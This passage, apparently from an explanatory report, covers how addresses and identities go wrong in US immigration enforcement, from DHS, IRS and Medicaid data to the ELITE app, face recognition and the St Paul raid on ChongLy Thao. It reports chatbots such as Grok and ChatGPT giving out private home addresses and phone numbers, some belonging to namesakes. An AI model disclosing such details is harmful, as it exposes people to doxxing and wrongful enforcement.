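Government files, like a broker's, can contain unusable addresses, even when people supply the addresses themselves. For *DHS Does Not Have Assurance That All Migrants Can Be Located Once Released into the United States* (2023), the homeland security inspector general reviewed 981,671 records that the Border Patrol made between March 2021 and August 2022. In more than 177,000 of them, about 18%, the address was missing, was not valid for delivery or was not a legitimate place to live.

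Many addresses also appeared on more than one migrant's record. Some of that reuse is innocent, since families travel together and a shelter or charity may receive hundreds of people. But a shared address is still poor evidence of where any one of them lives, and officers who go there will probably meet someone else first.

The other 82% of records had an address that could receive post, but that does not show that the migrant lived there. People at the border generally give the address they are heading for, often the home of a relative or sponsor, so it can already be wrong when an agent records it.

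In 2025 the administration turned to two much larger files. In April the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with DHS. ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000, or less than 4%.

Tax law lets the IRS share taxpayer information for some criminal investigations, but the requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address. This rule protects privacy and also serves as a crude identity check, because a namesake is unlikely to have used the same address. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in Washington, halted the IRS's sharing with ICE in November 2025. In February 2026, an IRS official told the court that the agency had released some addresses even though the address ICE supplied was incomplete or insufficient, and estimated that these were under 5% of the 47,000 released. But later that month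 the judge found that the IRS had made about 42,695 unlawful disclosures. In a separate case brought by immigrants' groups, an appeals court declined that same month to block the data-sharing agreement.

These counts measure breaches of tax law, and an unlawfully shared address may still be current. But they also show that the IRS released tens of thousands of addresses without making the comparison that would have caught some false matches.

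The second file came from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A July 2025 agreement gave ICE access to data on about 79 million enrollees. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco barred immigration officers from using data from the 20 states that had sued. In December, he ruled that from January 2026 they could receive basic details, including addresses, of people in the country unlawfully, but not health information.

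One advantage of tax and Medicaid addresses over a credit header is that people normally renew them about once a year. The address on file can still be wrong for most of a year if someone moves just after filing a tax return. Sharing the files may also make them less accurate, because people who fear deportation have a reason not to report a move. Nina Wang, a policy associate at Georgetown's privacy centre, warned in 2021 that this fear could keep people from basic services, according to The Baron.

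### ChongLy Scott Thao

On 18 January 2026, immigration agents broke into a rented house in St Paul, Minnesota, looking for two men. They took away ChongLy Scott Thao, a 56-year-old US citizen with no criminal record. The raid was part of Operation Metro Surge, which had brought thousands of federal officers to the state.

Thao had lived there for two years with his son Chris, his daughter-in-law Malai Hang and their four-year-old son, according to the family's account in Sahan Journal (2026). At about 1.30pm Hang heard knocking and ran to Thao's bedroom, where he told her not to answer. Officers shouted through the door for the family to show identification. Hang said they then broke the door down and came in with guns drawn, without announcing that they were from ICE. Thao counted at least eight agents inside and about seven outside. The family said the agents searched the house without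 showing a warrant and never named the people they wanted.

The agents handcuffed Thao as he came out of his bedroom. He said in an interview that he wanted his daughter-in-law to fetch his ID, but the agents weren't interested in it (Brook, 2026, *A U.S. citizen says ICE forced open the door*). They led him outside in 10°F (about −12°C) weather, wearing shorts and Crocs, with a baby's blanket round his shoulders.

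The agents drove Thao around for about an hour and asked where he had been born and whether he had a visa. By his account, they photographed and fingerprinted him and searched for him on their laptops, but found nothing. He told them he had become a citizen about 20 years earlier. They also showed him photographs of two men and asked if he knew them and where they lived, but he did not know them. The agents then drove him home, had him show the identification he had offered at the start, and left without apologising.

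DHS defended the raid as a "targeted operation" against two convicted sex offenders. It said Thao lived with them, matched their description and had refused fingerprinting and facial identification. The refusal and Thao's account can both be true if he refused in the house and the agents took his prints later. The family denied that either man lived there. Brook found neither the residents nor the property's owner on the state's sex offender registry.

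### Where the two men were

Three days later, DHS named its targets as Kongmeng Vang and Lue Moua and described both as at large in St Paul. But Moua was in a state prison. Melo and McWright found in state records that he had been in custody for kidnapping since September 2024 and was due for release in January 2027 (*DOJ says Hmong grandfather pulled from his St. Paul house*). Before he was taken into custody, he was homeless, and in 2023 he was living in a tent by a lake.

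ICE had good reason to know that Moua was in prison, because it had already lodged a detainer for him there. State corrections officials said ICE should have known (Wight, 2026, *ICE target was already in prison when agents detained St. Paul man*). DHS replied by calling on Minnesota's governor and the mayor of Minneapolis to turn Moua over, and said it needed more information from local police. This explains little, because the prison already had ICE's request. Someone who checked Moua's name and birth date against the state's prison records, or ICE's own list of detainers, could have removed him from the list of people to look for at the house.

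A birth date was essential because there were two men named Lue Moua. The man in prison was born in 1973. Melo and McWright found another, born in 1986, whom DHS had also listed as at large. He was on supervised release after a drug conviction. If ICE wanted him, it could have asked the Ramsey County probation officer responsible for him.

The same reporters searched public records, which showed Vang living a few hours away in another state. Those records may also be out of date, so they are weaker evidence than a prison record. ICE had held Vang from November 2016 to April 2017, after an immigration judge ordered his removal, and the reporters could not establish why ICE had not deported him.

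### Why ICE chose the house

DHS has changed how it describes the link between the men and the house. At first it said Thao lived with them. By the Wednesday after the raid, a spokesperson said only that the two "had ties to the property", as quoted in The Christian Post's *US citizen in Minnesota says ICE unlawfully detained him*. In April DHS said officers were executing a warrant and had concluded from surveillance and intelligence that the men had ties to the house, according to Reuters' *Minnesota county probes federal arrest as possible kidnapping* (2026). DHS added that officers routinely hold everyone in a house during an operation.

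Saying that someone has "ties" to a house is a much weaker claim than saying they live there. A former tenant has ties to a house, and so does someone who once had post sent there. The older Moua had been in prison for the previous 16 months, so surveillance during that time cannot have shown him at the house. It could have shown Vang or a visitor who resembled one of the men, but DHS has published no evidence that it did.

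The Thao family suspects that ICE wanted a previous resident, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul ICE raid*. If so, the address was out of date, since the Thaos had lived in the house for two years. ICE could have found this out by asking the landlord who was renting the house and for how long.

A borrowed car is another possible explanation. Chris Thao said that before the raid, agents had stopped him on his way to work in a car that belonged to his cousin's boyfriend. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the boyfriend has the same first name as one of the men DHS was seeking. If agents used that name to link the car to their target, and then linked the car to the house, they would have had a current address for the wrong man. Comparing the boyfriend's full name and birth date with the target's would have helped in that case, but checking how old the address was would not have.

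No published evidence shows which explanation is right. ICE uses data brokers and AI systems elsewhere, and its address-finding app draws on CLEAR to rate how reliable an address is, but nothing published shows that either a broker or an AI system supplied the address in St Paul.

### The county's investigation

The Ramsey County sheriff opened a criminal investigation into possible burglary, false imprisonment and kidnapping. His investigators traced the number plates of the vehicles that took Thao away, but found the same plates had been on several vehicles, according to Ramsey County's *Choi v. U.S. DHS Complaint* (2026). They presume the men were DHS officers but have not been able to identify them. The county also says there is no indication that the officers had a warrant to enter or make an arrest, which contradicts DHS's account.

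The sheriff wrote to ICE on 24 February. At a meeting on 5 March, an ICE section chief told the county's investigator that he was not authorised to share the information, and did not say who was. On 20 March the Ramsey County Attorney's Office made a formal demand, *Touhy Demand for Information Concerning Criminal Investigation of January 18, 2026, Incident* (2026), for incident reports, body-camera footage, location data, internal correspondence, DHS's rules on entering homes and the names of officers who were involved off-site. Those officers and their messages could show where the address came from.

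ICE asked for more time in April and again in May, then stopped replying. The county sued on 15 July. Six days later, DHS refused the request, saying that the information was sensitive, might identify officers and would take resources to produce, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Choi v. U.S Department of Homeland Security* (2026). NextShark's *Feds sued over handling of Hmong man dragged from St. Paul home* reported that DHS has also called the investigation a "political stunt".

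In October DHS asked the court to dismiss the case or rule in its favour without a trial, and the county asked for a ruling in its own favour. The judge is due to hear both motions on 16 February 2027. By July the county had not decided whether it had grounds to charge anyone. Thao said in January that he planned to bring his own civil rights suit.

### Signs of a stale address

The best first check is whether the target is in custody. The search takes minutes, and a positive result rules out every home address. The search needs a full name and birth date. Without them, the requester may mistake a namesake in prison for the target and wrongly stop looking, or miss the target among several people with the same name.

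After that, it helps to search for the address as well as the person. Searching the target's name returns every house ever linked to that name, while searching the address may show that another household has since moved in.

| Sign | What may have happened | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| The entry is recent but the account behind it is old | A company keeps resending an old address | The date on which the target last gave or confirmed the address |
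| The target rented, and the last confirmation is over three years old | The target has moved and someone else lives there | The current tenant's name and move-in date, from the owner |
| The target's records stop suddenly | The target is in custody, has left the country or has died | Prison, jail, detainer, deportation and death records, by name and birth date |
| Another household appears at the address after the target's last entry | New occupants have moved in | The start date of the new household's lease or utility account |
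| The only link is a joint loan or shared bill | The home belongs to a relative or former spouse | A dated record that the target alone supplied |
| The only link is a vehicle | The driver borrowed it, or its owner is a namesake | The registered owner's full name and birth date |
| Many unrelated people have used the address | It is a shelter, a charity or a place to collect post | The type of building, and whether anyone lives there |
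| Letters come back, or a later record shows another state | The target has moved or never lived there | The dates of both addresses, and where each came from |

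## Addresses supplied by AI systems

A language model can produce an address that no record has ever connected with the target, in the same format and tone as a correct one. It generates text one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far, and does not look anything up unless a developer has connected it to a search engine, a database or a set of documents. An out-of-date address in a broker's file, by comparison, was usually somebody's home once, and a requester can ask the broker where it came from.

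### Four routes to a wrong address

A model can invent an address for a target when its training data contained nothing about where the target lives. It was trained on a vast number of other addresses, so it can still produce a house number, a common street name, a town that fits the target's job or surname, and a postcode that fits the town. Each part is plausible, but no source links the whole address to the target. The address may well exist, because many towns have an Oak Street and most plausible numbers on it belong to a house. Whoever lives there has no connection with the target, not even a similar name.

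A model can also reproduce a real address from its training data. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports finding substantial numbers of home addresses, birthdays and email addresses in C4 English, a public collection of web text that developers widely use for training. The researchers also asked Meta's Llama 3.2 for people's personal details and told it not to search the internet. They concluded that the risk of leakage was real.

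The main weakness of a recalled address is its age. C4 comes from an April 2019 web crawl, so any address in it is more than seven years old, even if the model is new. If 12% of people move each year, about 41% would still be at the same address after seven years. If 20% of renters move each year, about 21% would. The answer usually gives no date that would warn the requester.

An AI assistant that searches the web for a person's address can return one that is real, and possibly current, but belongs to a namesake. The assistant writes its answer from the pages its search finds. If the name is common, those pages describe several people, and sites that sell personal records often list similar names one below another. The model may take the most prominent entry or combine one person's age with another's street. Its answer may also leave out the middle initial or birth year that would have exposed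 the mistake.

Finally, a model can misread a document it is given and copy the wrong address. A rap sheet, which is a person's record of arrests and prosecutions, may list a different address for each arrest, and other papers in the same file may include the address of a court, a victim or a relative.

An AI system may supply a real address from a document but attach it to the wrong person. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) found a similar problem with names when it compared a model's identification of speakers in public meeting transcripts with a research assistant's. When the two did not match, the model's name appeared elsewhere in the same transcript 86% of the time, so the model had mostly attached a real name to the wrong passage. If the same is true of addresses, a requester who checks only that the address appears somewhere in the document will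 miss most of these errors. The requester has to read the passage to see whose address it is.

Without web search or a document, a model can only recall an address or invent one. With search, it can draw on web pages, so more of the errors come from namesakes, outdated pages and misreading. The requester also gets a link, and can check whose address the page gives and when the page was written.

A model that can search the web can still invent an address when the search finds nothing useful, and a link next to an address does not prove that the linked page contains it. Search can also return false information that somebody has planted. *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini on Google summaries that displayed fake customer-service numbers, which fraudsters had put online for that purpose.

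### Futurism's test of Grok

In December 2025 the news site Futurism asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. The reporters used the free web version and gave it little more than a name. Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reported these results:

| What Grok returned | Number of names | Share of 33 | Whom a visitor would probably meet |
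|---|---|---|---|
| A correct, current home address | 10 | 30% | The right person or their household |
| A home address that used to be correct | 7 | 21% | A later occupant |
| A correct work address | 4 | 12% | The right person or their colleagues |
| Details of other people | About 12 | 36% | A stranger, often with a similar name |

Grok also refused one request outright. That makes 34 results for 33 names, so either the categories overlap or "a dozen" is approximate. At least one list of people with similar names also included the right person's current address.

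Grok gave a past or present home address for the right person in 17 cases, and 10 of those addresses (59%) were current. That is about the share one would expect to be current among four-year-old addresses if 12% of people move each year. Dupré reported that Grok appeared to draw on the many websites that collect personal records. If so, its addresses would go out of date much as a broker's do. Fresher data would not have fixed the dozen results that were for other people.

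The test covered only 33 names, so its result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 17% to 47%. The reporters also needed a way to know each person's correct address, so the names were probably not a random sample of the population.

They also gave Grok only a name, which makes people hardest to tell apart. An officer normally has a date of birth as well. Grok often listed people with similar names and asked for more information. This is better for a requester than a single address because it shows that there are several candidates, but only if the requester doesn't simply take the first one.

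ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests on privacy grounds, so the test gives no error rate for them. Whether an assistant should answer such requests is a separate question from how accurate its answers are.

In a smaller test the following May, two of the chatbots reversed their earlier behaviour. For *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked five assistants for his own details. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused to give his private number. ChatGPT gave a phone number and an address that had both been his, apparently from a PDF of a records request he had made in 2016. It said it could not verify whether the number was still active. When Novak then asked for another number for Matt Novak in California, ChatGPT gave one for a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area.

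This is one man's experience, and he is a journalist whose name appears widely online. But two of the four routes, an old document and a namesake, turned up within a few questions. The reversal between Grok and ChatGPT also shows how quickly such tests become outdated. Companies change their models and filters, so a refusal or error rate from one month may not hold the next.

Yael Eiger, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, is working with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on how people can use chatbots to find personal information, and a larger study may follow. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), a short note from May, described the work as ongoing and gave no error rates.

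### Strangers' phone numbers as business contacts

Between August and October 2026, at least eight strangers called or messaged Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, because a chatbot had given them his mobile number. Fernando described the case to the newspaper El País, and Rueda retells it. One woman asked where her online pharmacy order was, another person was waiting for mangoes in Toledo, and a third asked where to take a car to be washed.

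The woman sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Gemini Flash had also supplied the number to most of the other enquirers. The exception was a Russian man looking for work as a cook, who had got it from ChatGPT as a restaurant's number.

Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that the cause is still uncertain and that experts are investigating it. According to Rueda, a number can appear online near a word such as "pharmacy", in an old advertisement or directory, and a model learns the association. When someone asks for a pharmacy's contact and the model lacks the right number, it gives that one instead.

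The models may also have invented the number. Models do not invent numbers at random, so if Fernando's number has a simple pattern, two companies' models could have produced it separately. If it has no such pattern, the match points to a shared source, such as an old web page. There are 100 million nine-digit numbers that begin with 6, as many Spanish mobile numbers do, and two models picking at random would almost never produce the same one.

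Either way, a plausible contact detail is likely to belong to someone. Novak mentions a similar case, reported by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review, in which an Israeli software developer began getting customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Fernando could correct each caller but not the model, so the calls kept coming. Peter Sean Brown likewise could not correct ICE's database.

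A wrong telephone number can be discovered quickly and with little harm, because whoever answers can say it is wrong. The woman with the pharmacy order apologised and sent the screenshot. A wrong address may go uncorrected until someone opens the door, and officers who expect a target to lie about his identity have a reason not to believe that person.

### Telling two people apart

An assistant that finds two candidates must work out which one fits. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this task in July with 2,925 questions about scientists.

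The researchers took profiles of scientists linked to Wikipedia, removed the names and looked for very similar pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a description that fitted both people, then added one fact that ruled out only one of them. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein but end with the fact that this physicist did not formulate special relativity. The models under test had to choose between the two names without web search.

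Each model answered every question twice, once with the two names and both profiles, and once with only the names, so that it had to supply the facts itself.

| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with both profiles |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.90% | 0.17% |
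| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.22% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.76% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.50% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.15% | 0% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may understate how often it makes mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

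The models made many of the errors despite knowing the relevant facts. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts for each scientist separately. Claude on its low setting answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, yet it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. A correct answer to a factual question about the target is therefore weak evidence that an assistant used that fact when it chose an address. The errors also can't be explained simply by a preference for the more famous name, because the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one.

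For address searches, the gap between the two columns matters most. A model given both candidates' records makes far fewer mistakes than one that relies on names and its training data. A requester who uses AI to compare people should therefore supply the records, including those of the leading namesake.

The study does not show how often an assistant returns a namesake's address. The scientists in its test profiles had similar careers but different names, and the models had to choose between two people, one of whom was always the correct answer. In a real search, the correct answer may be "neither" or "not enough information". The profiles also contained the fact needed to tell the two people apart. An assistant that finds only the namesake's page has nothing to compare it with, so the near-zero error rates in the right-hand column do not apply to it.

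*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested how similar names affect models' judgments of whether two mentions in historical records refer to the same person from the Mongol world. Qwen3-8B, a small model, correctly linked all 54 pairs that did. All 13 of its errors merged two different people. In 10 of those cases, it had answered correctly when given only the context, then incorrectly once the researchers restored the names. In some cases, its explanation noted that the dates, places or family did not fit, but it still answered that the two were the same. Larger models may do better. Reading a model's explanation as well as its answer may reveal evidence against a match.

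A second model is not much of a safeguard either. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) describes an attempt to find duplicate names among transport researchers, in which two Claude models judged each pair separately. For seven pairs, both models were at least 80% confident that the two names belonged to the same person. Human reviewers confirmed six. The seventh was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two people with different Korean given names who had worked with the same colleagues. Both models relied on the same misleading evidence, so their agreement added almost nothing. Seven pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistake resembles confusing the father and son at one address.

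### ELITE

Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE) is the best-documented AI system that an enforcement agency uses to obtain addresses. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said the app comes standard on every deportation officer's phone. Public knowledge of how ELITE works comes mainly from an official inventory entry and a leaked user guide, which describe different parts of the system.

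The DHS entry *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* covers the language models ICE has used since 7 June 2025 to extract addresses from records that are slow for officers to read, such as rap sheets and warrants. Their makers trained these commercial models on public data, and DHS limits their use to this task. The software puts the extracted addresses into a standard format and adds them to leads. Officers then decide which leads to act on and share those with other offices.

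According to DHS, ICE uses models to work from documents rather than asking a chatbot where someone lives. The models are therefore less likely to invent an address, and the main risk is that they misread one. The address may also be outdated, since a model can correctly copy it from a 2015 arrest record even though the target moved out years ago.

According to the user guide, which Joseph Cox (2026) described in 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, officers see potential targets on a map. Selecting one opens a file with the person's name, photograph, date of birth, immigration file number and full address. The file also lists the source of the address and an "address confidence score" out of 100, which depends on the source and on how recent the data are. The guide's two example scores are 98.95 and 77.25. Possible sources include the Department of Health and Human Services, the immigration benefits agency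 USCIS and "CLEAR", probably the Thomson Reuters product. No public evidence shows that a language model calculates the score or indicates whether addresses that models extract from warrants receive one.

Officers can select people one at a time or select everyone inside an area they draw, according to The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid*. The guide also indicates that officers may need to turn off normal safeguards during "special operations" against predefined groups, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

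DHS says that ELITE's output is not a principal basis for any decision that significantly affects people, because officers review and validate the output and base enforcement decisions on a full investigation. In January, DHS therefore included ELITE among the 46 uses it exempted from the rules on high-impact AI, FedScoop reported.

Testimony from an Oregon lawsuit over warrantless arrests gives that account some support. According to The Daily Beast's *ICE agents bare surveillance tech use in deportation frenzy*, an ICE officer identified in court papers as J.B. said the app could show 100% and still be wrong about where a person lived. "You still do your checks," he added.

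But J.B. also described officers using the number to decide where to go. He said they would not go to a house if it had one pin and the likelihood that the person lived there was "like 10 percent". They preferred areas with more pins. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reported that Judge Mustafa Kasubhai, in a February 2026 opinion, noted testimony that ELITE's leads were generally "not accurate". A person could appear on the map just because they had once had contact with the immigration authorities, even if they had since become a citizen.

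The same opinion describes a weak check in Woodburn, where officers saw a man get into a van, looked up its number plate and found that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving. DHS's safeguard depends on officers checking more carefully than this. According to Loftus, the officers now include many recruits from a hiring surge that coincided with cuts to training.

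### What a score of 77.25 would have to mean

Address scores are calibrated if the target lives at s% of the addresses with a score of s. If 77.25 were a calibrated probability, about 23 of every 100 addresses with that score would be wrong, compared with about one in 100 at 98.95. An officer who drew a shape around 40 people, each with a score of 77.25, should then expect about nine wrong addresses.

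The guide's description doesn't establish that the number is a likelihood, although J.B. treated it as one, as does Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*. A developer can build a score by adding points if an address comes from a trusted agency and deducting points for each month of its age. Higher-scoring addresses may then be right more often than lower-scoring ones, but the score doesn't give the probability that an address is right, so addresses with 77 points could be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time.

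The two decimal places suggest more precision than any realistic test could support. Measuring the share of addresses scored around 77 that are correct to within one percentage point would take about 6,750 checks, while measuring it to within five points would take about 270. ICE pays skip tracers and private investigators to verify addresses, so it may already have the results it needs. It would have to group those results by score, count how many addresses were right, and include some low-scoring addresses that officers would normally skip. It would also have to separate cases where the target lives elsewhere from cases where nobody answered.

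A score can be calibrated on average and still mislead for particular people. In an invented example, half the addresses scored 77 belong to homeowners and are right 92% of the time, while the other half belong to renters and are right 62% of the time. The average is 77%, which matches the score, but 38 of every 100 renters' addresses are wrong.

The score also covers only some possible errors. If it depends only on source and recency, it will not fall when a model copies the victim's address from a new warrant, because the source is still a court and the date is recent. It also does not measure whether the record belongs to the target. In the earlier example with a common name and full birth date, the record had a 67% chance of being the right one. If the score of 77.25 means a 77.25% chance that the record's address is right, the chance that both the record and the address are right is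 about 52% (0.67 × 0.7725).

Neither the score nor the extraction has been publicly validated. In September 2026, *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found that the public record still lacked information on ELITE's accuracy, its exact data sources and its safeguards for human review. ICE or Palantir may have run tests without publishing the results. Without published results, an officer can reasonably use the score to decide which address to check first, but has no basis for treating a score of 98.95 as near-certainty.

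A federal law on computer matching might have provided another check. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues explain that it requires agencies running a "matching program" to notify the people concerned and let them verify the information before acting against them. It is unclear whether ELITE counts as such a programme, and there is no sign that anyone on its map has received a notice.

### AI agents for skip tracing

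An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as running a search, reading the results and deciding what to search for next. ICE has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to AI Solutions 87, a company that sells agents for skip tracing, according to 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents*. Procurement records show the services were for the branch of ICE that arrests and deports people. ICE's chief information officer has played down the agency's use of agents, but he may not have been counting those that contractors run.

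The company's website claims that its agents "deliver rapid acceleration in finding persons of interest and mapping their entire network". There are no public figures for how often the agents find the right person or attach a stranger to someone's "network". A requester who buys such a service would need to ask for a test on people whose addresses the requester already knows, including some with common names and some whom the agents should fail to find.

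When an AI agent runs a chain of searches, one wrong match can produce more. Suppose the agent searches for a target's name and city and picks a namesake's record. It then adds the namesake's birth date to the next search, which returns the namesake again. Searches of two more databases return the same person. The agent reports four matching sources, although the last three matches all follow from the first mistake. ICE's papers on Brown had the same flaw, because the birth date in them was already his own.

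An agent could also make searches safer. It could compare every result with the birth date in the original case file, check whether a new household has moved into the address and search prison records, all of which a hurried investigator may skip. No published source shows whether the product ICE bought works this way. Producing leads faster makes searches less safe if the number of people checking them stays the same, because ten times as many leads would leave a tenth of the time for each one.

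### Signs of an unsupported address

Asking the model whether it is sure, or repeating the question, is a poor way to detect wrong answers. Hu and colleagues tested several automatic methods for detecting wrong answers from another model, Llama 3.1. They scored each method by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Methods that measured the model's uncertainty, such as by checking whether repeated answers disagreed, scored 0.53 to 0.58 because the model was often confidently wrong. A tool that checked the answers against the scientists' profiles scored 0.81 with a one-sided check and 0.99 when it weighed both candidates.

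Asking for the same address twice can signal a problem if the answers differ, but matching answers are little evidence that the address is correct, so the requester has to check the source.

| Sign | What may have happened | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| The answer gives no source, or only "public records" | The model invented the address or recalled it from training data | The original record. If nobody can produce one, the address is not even a lead |
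| The linked page does not contain the address | The model invented it or mixed up two pages | The full text of the page |
| The same question produces different addresses | The model is filling a gap | The source of each address, if there is one |
| The source is an old PDF or an undated page | The address was right years ago | The date when the target last confirmed it |
| The page lists several people with the name | The address is a namesake's | Full date of birth and middle name, from the case file |
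| The explanation mentions an age, town or relative that doesn't fit | The model merged two people | Each conflicting detail, against the case file |
| The source document contains several addresses | The model copied the wrong one | The passage around the address, and whose it is |
| Several databases agree, but the agent took its search terms from the first result | One early mistake produced all the matches | A fresh search that uses only details from the case file |
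| A high score comes without a source or date | The number may not be a probability | The source, the date and any published test of the score |

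## Identifying a person from a face match

Police sometimes have a picture of the person they want but no name. They can search for the face with software that returns the people who look most like it. The name they get may belong to someone who has never been to the city where the crime took place.

### How a one-to-many search works

Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one comparison, because the software only checks whether two faces belong to the same person. Police usually run one-to-many searches. An operator uploads a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, and the software converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that describes it. The software then compares this template with the template of every picture in a gallery, such as a state's driving licence and booking photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the pictures with the highest scores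 form a list of candidates.

A search can return a list of faces even if the target isn't in the gallery. If an agency sets the software to show the ten closest faces, it will always show ten, and all of them will be other people if the target isn't there. Some systems show only faces that score above a cut-off, so they can return nothing, but a close look-alike may still score high enough to appear.

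Even when the target is in the gallery, a search may not rank the right face first. Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition Evidence* (2026) describes two searches from a murder case against Tybear Miles. One ranked him eighth of ten candidates, while the other returned five different pictures of him as its top five results. An officer who looked only at the top result of the first search would probably have pursued someone else.

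### Why large galleries produce look-alikes

Suppose that software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. FACES, a face-search system that Florida police share, held more than 38.5 million pictures in 2022, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the ACLU, a civil liberties group, filed in a lawsuit over the arrest of Robert Dillon. At that rate, searching them all would produce more than 38 false matches. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, advertises more than 50 billion pictures, according to Futurism's *Panopticon Problems*. Searching those would produce more than 50,000 false matches.

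Many of these pictures show the same people, so the number of different strangers would be smaller. Police also normally see only the few closest matches, but those are the strangers who look most like the target, so they are the hardest to rule out by eye.

A stricter cut-off helps. In another invented example, the software makes one false match per 100 million comparisons and finds the target 90% of the time when the target is in a gallery of 30 million.

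| Situation | Correct matches per search | False matches per search | Share of returned faces that are the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is certainly in the gallery | 0.90 | 0.3 | 75% |
| The target has an even chance of being there | 0.45 | 0.3 | 60% |
| Even chance, and ten times as many false matches | 0.45 | 3 | 13% |
| The target is not in the gallery | 0 | 0.3 | 0% |

A poor probe image could make false matches more likely. People in licence and booking photographs face the camera in good light, while surveillance cameras often catch a face from above, in shadow or at low resolution. A blurred face gives the software less detail to distinguish people, and can also make it miss the real target.

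The rate of false matches also depends on the person's race and sex. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms for the US standards agency, NIST, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019). In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In one-to-many searches, African American women had higher rates of false matches. The gaps varied greatly between algorithms, and some of the most accurate ones showed very little difference. Developers have improved their software since 2019, so these figures shouldn't be applied to current products. They also come from official photographs, so they don't show how often a still from a shop's camera leads to the wrong person.

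### What a 93% match means

Police reports often give a similarity score as a percentage. The score measures how close two templates are, on a scale the developer chose. As with ELITE's address scores, a requester shouldn't read it as the chance that the match is right.

A high match score can be misleading. At a casino in Reno, Nevada, facial recognition software matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned, and a police officer arrested Killinger. A former security guard at the casino has since sworn that up to half of the system's alerts were false, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. He described up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, but the casino's security director put the false-alert rate at about 10%.

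Killinger had a valid driving licence in his own name. The arresting officer suggested that Killinger might have got it with help from someone at the state's motor vehicle department. A detective later watched video of the banned man and saw that Killinger was a different person.

### Why a lineup does not confirm the match

After a face search, police often show the candidate's photograph to a witness among five or so others. If the witness picks the candidate, that is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the software selected the candidate for resembling the culprit, while police chose the other photographs, called fillers, for resembling the candidate. An innocent candidate will therefore usually look more like the culprit than any filler does.

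A witness's identification is weaker evidence if an innocent candidate would be a look-alike. For example, suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of being the culprit and a witness would pick the real culprit 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent candidate only 10% of the time, being picked raises the candidate's chance of guilt to 92%. If the witness would pick an innocent look-alike 60% of the time, it raises that chance to only 67%.

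An officer who compares the two photographs has the same difficulty, and may also defer to the computer. The ACLU cites average error rates of about 30% among professional face examiners in simulated searches.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida relied on this kind of confirmation when it arrested Jalil Richardson over a stolen car. Face-search software had reported an 85% match, and investigators then showed lineups to the car's buyer and his brother. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 86 days in jail, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reported that the sheriff's office objected to the phrase "police AI misidentification" because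 the victim had picked Richardson from a lineup. But the lineups weren't independent of the search, because the software had already singled out Richardson as someone who looked like the seller.

Detroit no longer lets police arrest someone based on a lineup that came from a face search, and Indiana bars arrests based only on a face search and a lineup.

### Robert Dillon

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning an officer watched the restaurant's surveillance video and photographed the screen with his phone. In the photographs the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The ACLU alleges that police used these pictures, or ones of similar quality, for the face search, although they had access to the video.

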